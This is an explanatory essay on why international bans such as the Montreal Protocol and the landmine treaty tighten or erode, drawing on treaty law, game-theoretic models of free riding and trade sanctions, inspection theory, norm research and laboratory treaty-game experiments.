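# Why some international technology bans tighten over time while others erode

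## What it means for a ban to tighten or erode

An international ban is a treaty in which states promise not to make, use, trade or do a particular thing. Governments have written such treaties on poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear explosions, landmines, ozone-depleting chemicals and commercial whaling. These treaties fare very differently after they are signed. In November 2026 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, met in Kigali and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, agreed on US$695 million to help developing countries carry out the next cuts. In February 2026 Poland left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and its deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that Poland would use such mines to defend its eastern border.

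Both treaties outlaw things that many countries once produced in quantity, and most of the world's governments joined both. Members of the ozone treaty are still funding new cuts after almost forty years, while the landmine treaty has begun to lose members. The difference comes partly from how the treaties work and partly from outside events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has no counterpart in the ozone treaty's history. The reasons matter to anyone drafting a new ban, including those who propose to limit the computing power that goes into AI models.

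### Four measures

A ban tightens when its strictness, range, membership or compliance increases, and erodes when any of them decreases. Strictness is how much the rules demand. A cut to zero is stricter than a cut by half, and stricter still if it is due ten years sooner. Range is the set of things the rules apply to. Membership is the number of parties, which are states that have consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. Compliance is how far the parties do what they promised.

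A ban's range can shrink even if its text stays the same. If a ban lists particular products and industry invents a new one, the ban doesn't cover it and so applies to a smaller share of what matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?* describes this as one of arms control's persistent weaknesses, and cites cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles as areas where states have not yet agreed on any rules.

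Counting a treaty's members doesn't show how much each one matters to the ban. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization* lists 162 member states and 30 non-members. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports five recent departures and three new members. In the Convention's *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*, the treaty's president said that new ratifications had counterbalanced the exits. That is nearly right by number. But the five states that left are on or near Russia's border, where mines have an obvious military use, while two of the three new members are small Pacific island states. Six of the states that never joined, including China, Russia and the United States, may together hold tens of millions of mines.

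Whether countries comply with a ban is a separate question from how much harm the banned weapon still causes. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the mine ban. Those casualties reflect the ban's limited membership and are little evidence of whether its members comply.

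A treaty can gain on one measure while slipping on another. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol widened its range to include hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. One of these gases, HFC-23, is largely an unwanted by-product of making other chemicals, and the amount that scientists observe in the atmosphere does not match the emissions that countries report. At Kigali in 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily. Because of the mismatch, nobody can yet be sure how well the wider rule works, but it does not prove that any party is cheating, since a report can miss a source and an atmospheric estimate can be off.

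The four measures can also move in opposite directions, because a stricter rule gives reluctant states more reason to leave or stay out. There is no agreed way to combine them into a single score, so a claim that a ban is "working" is hard to interpret unless one knows which measure the speaker means.

### The parts of a treaty

Most of the procedures that treaties share follow rules that governments set down in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A state normally signs first. If the treaty also requires ratification, as most bans do, signing obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state accepts the treaty's obligations later, by ratifying it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval gives the state time to win approval at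 home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can usually accede afterwards, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. Drafters commonly require a set number of ratifications first, and some also require particular states to ratify. Requiring particular states protects members from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also lets each named state block entry into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has such a condition and is still not in force thirty years later. Even a treaty in force creates no duties for states outside it without their consent.

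Changing a treaty's rules normally takes an amendment, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Tightening a ban this way can therefore leave some parties under the new rule and others under the old one. Drafters can provide a faster route. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can adopt an "adjustment" that sets a stricter limit on a chemical already on the list, and it binds all of them without fresh ratification. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment.

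A state can also belong to a treaty without being bound by all of its rules. It can make a reservation when it joins, stating that it does not accept a provision or accepts it only in altered form. Under the whaling convention, a member can also formally object to a newly adopted rule and stay in the organisation without being bound by it. (Treaty lawyers also use "objection" for a protest against another state's reservation.) The landmine treaty allows no reservations, and under the Vienna Convention's default rule a state must withdraw from a whole treaty, not from single clauses. Unhappy members are more likely to leave a treaty that rules out partial exits, whereas they can stay in one that allows them while ignoring the rule that matters. A falling membership count therefore does not always indicate more erosion than a stable one.

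Verification covers the means by which parties check on one another, such as inspections, sensors and declarations of what each state holds. It does not punish violations. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Syria's government used chemical weapons hundreds of times after joining the treaty against them; other countries responded with sanctions and air strikes, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024. The legal remedies are also modest, and all of them loosen the treaty further. When one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A single party may suspend it for itself if the breach specially affects that party or radically changes the position of every party.

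Many bans also provide for review conferences, where the parties meet every few years to assess progress and plan ahead. The landmine treaty's members held one in Cambodia in late 2024 and, according to MAG, adopted an action plan and a political declaration reaffirming their commitment. About nine months later, Poland gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

States usually withdraw from a treaty under a clause in the treaty itself. The United Nations' *Poland: Notification of Withdrawal* (2025) reproduces the landmine treaty's clause, under which withdrawal takes effect six months after notice or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. The Polish government wrote that staying in put the country at a "grave disadvantage" because possible hostile actors might exploit its restraint. Poland could leave because it was at peace. Ukraine, which was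 at war, told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit, as ABC News noted. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on twelve months' notice. A treaty also does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number that first brought it into force, so a ban can lose many members and still bind the rest.

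Whether that persistence is good is debatable. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other arms control specialists and concluded that even partly successful treaties are worth keeping because later agreements may build on them. Bennett made an exception for treaties that are repeatedly violated, especially those between two countries, because ending them may do less harm than leaving them in place as proof that states can ignore them.

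### The bans under comparison

The table covers five groups of bans. Biological and chemical weapons each have their own row because separate treaties govern them. Party counts are rounded except for ozone, chemical weapons and landmines. "Flat" means no large change since the states agreed to the ban.

| Ban and year agreed | What it prohibits | Parties | Strictness | Range | Membership | Compliance |
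|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Making and consuming listed chemicals beyond set limits, falling to zero for most | 198 | Up | Up; HFCs added in 2016 | Up, now universal | High, with some unexplained emissions |
| Nuclear tests (1963, 1996) | 1963: explosions in the air, in space and under water. 1996: all explosions | About 125 (1963); just under 180 ratifications (1996, not in force) | Up on paper | Up on paper; underground tests added in 1996 | Up, but Russia revoked its 1996-treaty ratification in 2023 | Far fewer tests than before 1996 |
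| Biological weapons (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling germ and toxin weapons | Nearly 190 | Flat | Flat | Up | Uncertain; secret Soviet programme, no routine inspections |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Making, holding and using them | 193 | Flat | Slightly up; agents added to the control list in 2019 | Up, near universal | Mixed; declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used gas |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | Hunting large whales for commerce | Nearly 90 | Flat | Flat | Mixed; more members, but Japan left in 2019 | Mixed; smaller catches, but Norway and Iceland exempt themselves |
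| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Making, holding, transferring and using them | 162 | Flat | Flat | Up for 25 years, down slightly since late 2025 | Mostly good; Ukraine has used mines while a party |

Only the ozone treaty has clearly risen on strictness, range and membership together. Some of the contrast between the rows, however, reflects where each ban began. The weapons bans have flat entries under strictness partly because they started at zero, so the only way to tighten them was to improve the checking. The ozone treaty started with partial cuts, which left its members room to make deeper ones.

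Whaling is a practice, not a technology, and strictly speaking so is nuclear testing, since the test bans forbid explosions but not the bombs themselves. Whaling belongs here because its moratorium involves the same bargain as the other bans: each country gives up something it values, and all countries share the benefit whether or not they gave anything up. The moratorium is also the clearest example of members using formal objections to escape a rule. The basic method of catching whales has changed little since 1982, so new technology can hardly explain the moratorium's troubles, and the effect of its rules is easier to see. The whaling case doesn't show how a ban holds up when the banned thing itself keeps changing.

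### Why causes are hard to establish

Treaties are not assigned at random, because governments choose which problems to negotiate over, which clauses to write, and whether to join. If members of treaties with tough inspections tend to comply, the inspections may be the reason. But governments may also accept inspectors mainly where they have little to hide, in which case the treaty is wrongly credited for compliance that was easy anyway.

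The classic statement of this worry is *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996). Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that lapses call for help and better management, and that the same approach would extend cooperation. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the observation but rejected the inference. They argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If so, compliance rates are a poor way to compare treaties, because a ban that requires a real sacrifice may be violated more often than an undemanding one and still change behaviour more.

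Researchers have since tried to measure the problem. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) re-examined political scientist Beth Simmons's study of states that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The paper asked whether the promise held states to that policy or merely sorted out those already inclined to follow it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both, so evidence of sorting is not evidence against an effect. They then used matching, which compares states that made the commitment with otherwise similar states that did not, and found effects close in size to those Simmons had first reported. They attributed much of the disagreement to the choice of statistical model. If they are right, a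 reasonable change of method can change the estimated effect considerably, which leaves some doubt about the result.

Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, argued that a proper correction must account for what states wanted from treaties, and estimated those preferences before matching. Lupu reported that joining the convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's rights, while the covenant on civil and political rights and the convention against torture had no significant effect on violent abuses such as torture. Findings from human rights and monetary agreements apply only loosely to mines or refrigerants, but they make it hard to believe that all treaties matter or that none do.

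The same difficulty arises in arms control. Bennett lists militarily obsolescent, or relatively outdated, weapons among the areas where treaties have succeeded, and dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, among those where success has been mixed. States lose little by giving up a weapon their generals no longer want, so a long and orderly ban on one is little evidence of how well the treaty was worded. Bennett's ten treaties were also selected partly by screening for ratifications and compliance, which is sensible for learning how good treaties get made but much less useful for finding out what separates them from bad ones.

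Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they deal with selection in different ways. Game theorists avoid it because they can hold the difficulty of the problem fixed in a model and vary the rule. Experimenters can randomly assign volunteers to groups that play under different treaty rules, though the volunteers are often students playing for small sums. Statistical studies cover actual governments but depend on corrections for selection, like those von Stein and her critics disagree about. Histories of single bans show the order of events, such as whether industry found a substitute before or after the rule tightened, and whether a member turned against a treaty before or after its neighbour rearmed. But there are few such histories, and they leave out the bans that governments discussed but never agreed on, which may well have been the hard cases.

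## Theory: when a restriction gives states reasons to stay in

### Free riding on a plain ban

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how much a treaty can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member prefers to keep it, given what the others do. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing treaties do little better than no treaty.

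Imagine ten identical states that all emit the same pollutant. A state that stops loses 4 but brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten stop, each ends up 6 better off. But each state gets back only 1 of the 4 it loses, so stopping leaves it 3 worse off than if it had carried on, however many others stop. If nine stop and one carries on, the holdout free rides, gaining 9 and losing nothing. A treaty that only forbids the pollutant does not change these payoffs. Every state still wants the other nine to join but would rather stay out itself, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

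A small group can still hold together if its members would stop contributing once one of them left. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, calls this a carrot and a stick, because the group does more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates the limit on group size with an example. Each country has 5 units to keep or contribute, and each contribution gives every country 2. Three contributors get 6 each, more than the 5 they would have by keeping their units. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by contributing, so they would stop too. The country that left would then have only 5, so it stays. A fourth country would get 8 by joining but 11 by staying out, because it would receive 6 from the other three and keep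 its own 5. The agreement therefore stops at three members, however many countries there are.

In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett found that full cooperation can fail with as few as three countries for some problems and hold with two hundred for others. But worldwide cooperation is self-enforcing only when the gains from it are small. When the gains are large, members need stiff penalties to deter free riders, and these usually hurt the states that impose them, as Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). States that expect to deal with one another indefinitely could in principle sustain almost any agreement by threatening to abandon it after a violation. But they would soon find it worthwhile to reopen talks, and a state considering cheating can foresee that.

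The same article argues that a member can gain no more by cheating than by behaving like a non-member. So if the other members can make non-membership unattractive, a similar penalty will also deter cheating. Otherwise, penalties for cheating hardly matter, because a member can escape them by leaving. Keeping states in the treaty is therefore harder than deterring violations, and drafters who concentrate on violations neglect the harder problem.

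### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

Now suppose that the treaty's members refuse to trade the banned goods with outsiders, and that a state outside loses 0.5 for each member it can no longer trade with. If m states are already inside, joining changes a state's position by

1 − 4 + 0.5m

A state does better inside when m is at least 7, is indifferent when m is 6, and does better outside when m is lower. The tipping point, 6, is the gain from free riding (3) divided by the trade loss per member (0.5). If the trade loss were only 0.3 per member, the total loss in a world of ten states could not exceed 2.7. That is less than the gain from free riding, so there would be no tipping point.

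The threat turns joining into a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do what most others do. The two stable outcomes are nobody joining and everybody joining. The second is far better for all ten states, but a state that joins alone loses 3. Drafters can remove that risk with the entry-into-force clause. If the treaty binds no one until eight states have ratified it, each of the first eight knows it will have seven partners when its obligations begin.

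A member that is thinking of leaving makes the same calculation, except that m is now the number of other members. When all ten states are inside, staying is worth 1.5 to each. If two leave for reasons of their own, the remaining eight still gain 0.5 each by staying. A third exit leaves the other seven indifferent. After a fourth, the remaining six have only five partners each and lose 0.5 by staying, and every further exit makes staying worse. A treaty that has lost two of its ten members may therefore look weak but be quite stable, while one that has lost four will collapse even though most states still belong. Real states also differ in size, so one large market may count as much as several small ones.

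Some evidence suggests that governments respond this way. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between parties and non-parties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the refrigerant market shrinking for outsiders until joining became almost unavoidable. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) develops a way to estimate such effects from states' ratification dates, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as evidence that early ratifications of the protocol caused later ones.

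Trade threats can also fail. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from non-members, and he assumed that non-members would agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find that promise credible. If outsiders in the ten-state example retaliate, so that a member loses 0.5 for each state outside, the gain from joining becomes m − 7.5. A state then benefits from joining only when at least eight others are inside, and a full treaty can survive one exit but not two. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated a world with two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer. An embargo stabilised the treaty in some settings, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

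Members must also want to carry out the threat. Trade restrictions normally hurt both sides, but Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was believable mainly because of leakage, the tendency of production to move to countries outside a treaty. Members that had cut their own output gained by shutting out goods from countries that had not. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) contrasts two other cases. In 2003, after the World Trade Organization had ruled against US steel tariffs, the European Union prepared duties on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs before the duties began. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree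 to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a looser one and cancel the penalty.

Payments to reluctant states change the same calculation by making it more attractive to join. A payment of 2 lowers the threshold in the ten-state example from seven states to three. But Barrett points out that this moves the free-rider problem to the donors, each of which would prefer that the others paid. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett gives the 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals as an early success. It banned hunting at sea, redistributed the catch among its members, enforced participation and deterred newcomers from hunting.

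### When a rival stays outside

Barrett's models concern shared resources and pollution, where a country that free rides does not become a military threat to the others, as it can with weapons. Suppose that one of the ten states has an armed rival, and that giving up a weapon while the rival keeps it reduces the state's payoff by an extra 2. Joining is now worth 0.5m − 5. With the rival outside, there can be at most eight other members, and they would impose a trade loss of only 4, which is too small to make joining worthwhile.

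The two rivals could still join together. With all ten states inside, the extra disadvantage disappears and each rival gains 1.5 from membership. But either rival would lose by joining first, unless the treaty takes effect only after both ratify. The same problem arises when a member leaves. If one rival quits a full treaty, the other goes from gaining 1.5 by staying to losing 1, so it has reason to quit as well. The remaining eight are above the tipping point, so they still have reason to stay unless one of them also fears a state that has left. An arms ban can therefore lose its members in one region and keep them everywhere else.

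States can also value a ban for different reasons, unlike those in the example. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It finds that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government that joined for advantage has less reason to stay once its rival has caught up, even if both sides have complied fully.

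### How much the rules demand

The cost of joining has been fixed so far, but governments choose a treaty's terms and can lower the cost by demanding less. A treaty that required only a quarter of the cut would cost each state 1 and return 0.25, and with the same trade threat, joining would be worthwhile once two other states had joined. A treaty that required twice the cut would cost 8 and return 2, and joining would not be worthwhile however many others had joined. Tightening a ban therefore raises its tipping point, unless members increase the penalty for staying out or the cost of complying falls.

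In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom base their doubts about compliance rates on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their analogy, a school board member notices that an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals plays no more wrong notes than one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that cut its rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

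They illustrated the link between depth and punishment with two governments that would each set a 100 percent tariff without a deal. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of keeping the deal. A 5 percent cut survives if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. Even with endless retaliation, the governments could sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent.

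Arms control offers some support. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying with it would have been easy. The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was far more ambitious, and Downs and colleagues describe repeated violations, including a Japanese cruiser 20 percent over its announced size. They also note that stricter trade rules came with stronger penalties. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made retaliation against violators almost automatic, whereas the previous system had authorised it only once.

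These cases are counterexamples to the view that enforcement hardly matters, but they do not show how often it matters. Depth is also difficult to measure, because doing so requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues also conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation and compliance than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Deep cuts need no harsh penalties if such changes have made them easy. In 1996 they classed the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty, a judgement that can be checked against the treaty's later history.

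### Inspections and secrets

Retaliation of any kind depends on knowing who has cheated. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states rarely let inspectors go anywhere at any time, when doing so would make cheating almost impossible to hide and save both sides the cost of an arms race. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that help the other side in a war, such as weak defences, the layout of a base or officers who might be disloyal.

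In their model one state can arm secretly and the other watches. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

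Suppose, for example, that S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, a detection chance of about 11 percent is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the detection chance must be at least 71 percent. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Only the slower weapon, with the 10 percent chance of success, can then be limited. Weapons that resemble civilian goods are even harder to limit, because inspectors have to look more closely to reach the same confidence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines this problem in detail.

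Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on the great powers between the world wars, on the Cold War and on Iraq's dispute with the United States from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued. Most Cold War agreements limited things that each side could count without sending inspectors to the other's territory.

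The three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. The interwar evidence for the theory is also mixed. Coe and Vaynman say that limits on building large warships succeeded because spies could check them reliably, but the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both may be partly right, since the number of battleships is easier to verify than their weight.

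The model mainly explains why states fail to reach agreements, but it also covers how agreements end. A state may cheat in secret while inspections continue, or it may shut the inspectors out and then arm openly. Arming openly invites an immediate response, but shutting the inspectors out stops the other side from exploiting what they would have seen. The balance can also shift after the parties have signed. If new technology lets a state build a weapon faster or in smaller buildings, the existing inspections are no longer good enough. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to agreements between adversaries because it makes each less sure of how the other will behave.

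### Firms that come to want the ban

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker whose costs don't change. Inside each state, though, some firms lose from a ban and others gain, and the ban can change which firms gain. A chemical company that could make a safer substitute has little reason to do so while customers can buy the old product for less. Under a legal limit, the company can count on demand for the substitute to grow, so it pays for research and builds a factory. Its profits then depend on the limit, so it wants its own government to keep and tighten the rule and foreign governments to impose the same rule on its competitors. DuPont, which made both ozone-depleting chemicals and their replacements, is the usual example.

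In the ten-state example, substitutes that cut the cost of joining from 4 to 2 lower the threshold from seven states to three. If the cost falls below 1, a state benefits from joining even if no others do, and free riding is no longer a problem. Each tightening can then make the next one less costly, whereas the opposite happens when costs stay fixed.

The mechanism works only under particular conditions. Barrett notes that the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals were also the firms best placed to make the replacements, and calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". If newcomers make the substitute, the old producers gain nothing from the ban and will probably fight it. The mechanism applies poorly to weapons, because the main customer is the government and a manufacturer that stops making a banned weapon may have no civilian market to turn to.

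Firms can also develop an interest in prolonging a problem. The Kyoto Protocol let refrigerant manufacturers earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a climate-warming by-product. Barrett cites an estimate that they could make almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. An industry that still depends on the banned activity may also push its government to break the rules. Downs and colleagues argue that politicians deliberately keep penalties in trade agreements low enough that they can occasionally give in to such pressure.

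### Norms and the kinds of dispute that weaken them

Governments also care what other governments and their own citizens think of them. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, or shared standard of behaviour, spreads. Campaigners first persuade a few governments that a practice is wrong. Once enough have agreed (the paper suggests about a third of all states, including some whose cooperation the goal requires), others follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be respected. Finnemore and Sikkink called this a norm cascade. In the last stage, the norm becomes so familiar that officials hardly consider breaking it.

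The cascade has a tipping point, as trade restrictions do, and their effects can combine. If outsiders in the ten-state example also lose 0.1 in reputation for each member, the threshold falls from seven states to six. *Earth stewardship* similarly argues that the prisoners' dilemma of climate change becomes a coordination problem if each nation prefers to do its part as long as most others do, and that trade benefits for members can reinforce that preference.

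Disapproval is easier to impose than a trade embargo, but it depends on governments continuing to regard the practice as wrong. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann asked when open disagreement does lasting damage to a norm. They separated disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Arguing over application can strengthen a norm, because both sides accept it and have to spell out what it means. A norm is in danger when many states reject its central claim. On this view, a government that accepts a ban but says it does not cover a particular device does less harm than one that says civilised states need the weapon.

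In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a government is claiming an exception to a ban or rejecting it. A government that wants to leave a treaty has good reason to describe its case as exceptional, whether or not it believes this. If dozens of governments claim exceptions, the ban may lose its force even though none of them has rejected it.

### Predictions about exits

The table shows what each theory implies about which states will leave a ban, and what evidence would count against that theory. A formal objection, such as one made under the whaling convention, counts as an exit from the rule the state objects to.

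| Theory | Expected exits | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enforcing agreements | States that lose little by leaving go first, as do states whose armed rival is outside; exits speed up below the tipping point | A costly ban with no penalty for leaving keeps its members for decades |
| Depth of cooperation | Few while the rules are easy to follow; more when the rules tighten but the penalties do not | Rules become much more costly, penalties stay the same, and members stay and comply |
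| Transparency and security | States with much to hide restrict inspectors before leaving; others leave when they can no longer check a rival | Armed rivals keep a ban that neither can verify |
| Firms that make substitutes | Exits come from states whose industry still depends on the banned activity | States whose firms have switched to substitutes leave anyway, or rules keep tightening with no substitute in sight |
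| Norms | Exits spread after governments openly reject the ban's purpose; an exit that a government presents as exceptional stays isolated | Many governments reject the purpose and the ban holds, or one "exceptional" exit sets off many |

Several theories can predict the same exit. If a state leaves an arms ban soon after its neighbour has attacked another country, the threat from that neighbour is enough to explain the exit, but the government may also have stopped believing in the ban. Looking at which other states leave helps to distinguish these explanations. Security is the more likely cause if only the aggressor's neighbours leave, but if states with no armed rival begin to leave as well, the norm itself is probably weakening.

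## Laboratory experiments with treaty games

In a treaty game, volunteers stand in for states. Each person receives real money to keep or pay into a shared fund, and players can usually earn more by free riding, as in the ten-state example. The experimenter chooses one rule, such as having players grade one another's conduct, and randomly assigns people to play with or without it. A clear difference between the groups is then probably due to the rule.

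Barrett and his fellow economist Astrid Dannenberg have run a long series of these games with students at German universities. They leave climate change and trade out of the instructions, so the players respond to the payoffs rather than to their opinions about those subjects.

### A danger with a known or unknown threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether fear of a common disaster can make a group cooperate without penalties. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Only 100 cheap chips were available to each group, so avoiding the loss meant buying at least 50 expensive ones. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and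 pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups avoided the disaster when players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another 20 groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and players learned where only after buying. These groups bought just under 80 chips on average, about half as many as the others. Sixteen bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent, and all four suffered the loss.

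Consider a player deciding whether to buy one more €1 chip. If the group knows that it needs 150 and has 149, that chip saves the player €15. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Adding the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a euro, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. For a range R chips wide, the value to the buyer is

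15/R + 0.05

This equals the price of €1 when R is about 15.8. Cooperation should therefore survive when the threshold is slightly uncertain and fail once the range is wider than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each range.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
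|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None; one group cut its risk by 7 percentage points | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so they probably describe the same groups and do not count as a replication. The rows between them are the real test of the theory, and they fit it closely.

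These games model one kind of treaty, in which members share a goal, make voluntary pledges, and face no penalty for failure except the danger itself. Such a treaty can work, but only if everyone knows quite precisely the threshold at which the danger begins. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

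### Pledges and peer review

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own targets and other countries review their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, isolated the effect of the review. They had 195 students play in groups of five, with 100 chips per group. Disaster was certain if a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100. Some groups had no review. In others, the players graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

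Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. The largest gain came from grading at the end, when contributions averaged 19 percent more than without review and the average risk of disaster was 62 percent instead of 84. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the difference in contributions was of borderline statistical significance. With about ten groups per rule, the experiment was too small to show whether the effect was modest or absent. A laboratory version of pledge and review with different rules did improve outcomes, so the details of the procedure may matter.

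Groups under the same rule also differed widely. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those contained a player who gave very little in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.66 such players on average. Other members saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second stage. They could express disapproval by giving free riders bad grades, but the grades did not make free riding unprofitable.

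### Choosing a game with a tipping point

In theory, a treaty can do better if it makes contributing worthwhile once enough others contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people would choose such a treaty. Groups of five voted four times between two games and played five rounds after each vote. In the ordinary game, contributing cost a player 5 and gave 2 to everyone, including the contributor. Each player earned 10 if all contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a player always earned more by not contributing, whatever the others did. In the tipping game, players who didn't contribute received nothing from the others' contributions, so players earned more by contributing once two or three others did.

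For 20 groups, the tipping game also paid each player 10 if everyone contributed. Eleven groups chose it at the first vote, and all 20 had switched to it by the second. For another 20 groups, an extra cost reduced the payment to 8, to represent an enforceable treaty that is less efficient. None of these groups chose it at first, and ten never did. In the ordinary game, the share of players contributing fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the twentieth. Groups that voted for the tipping game soon had everyone contributing, with or without the extra cost. Groups that had cooperated fairly well in the ordinary game were slower to abandon it, which probably reduced their earnings.

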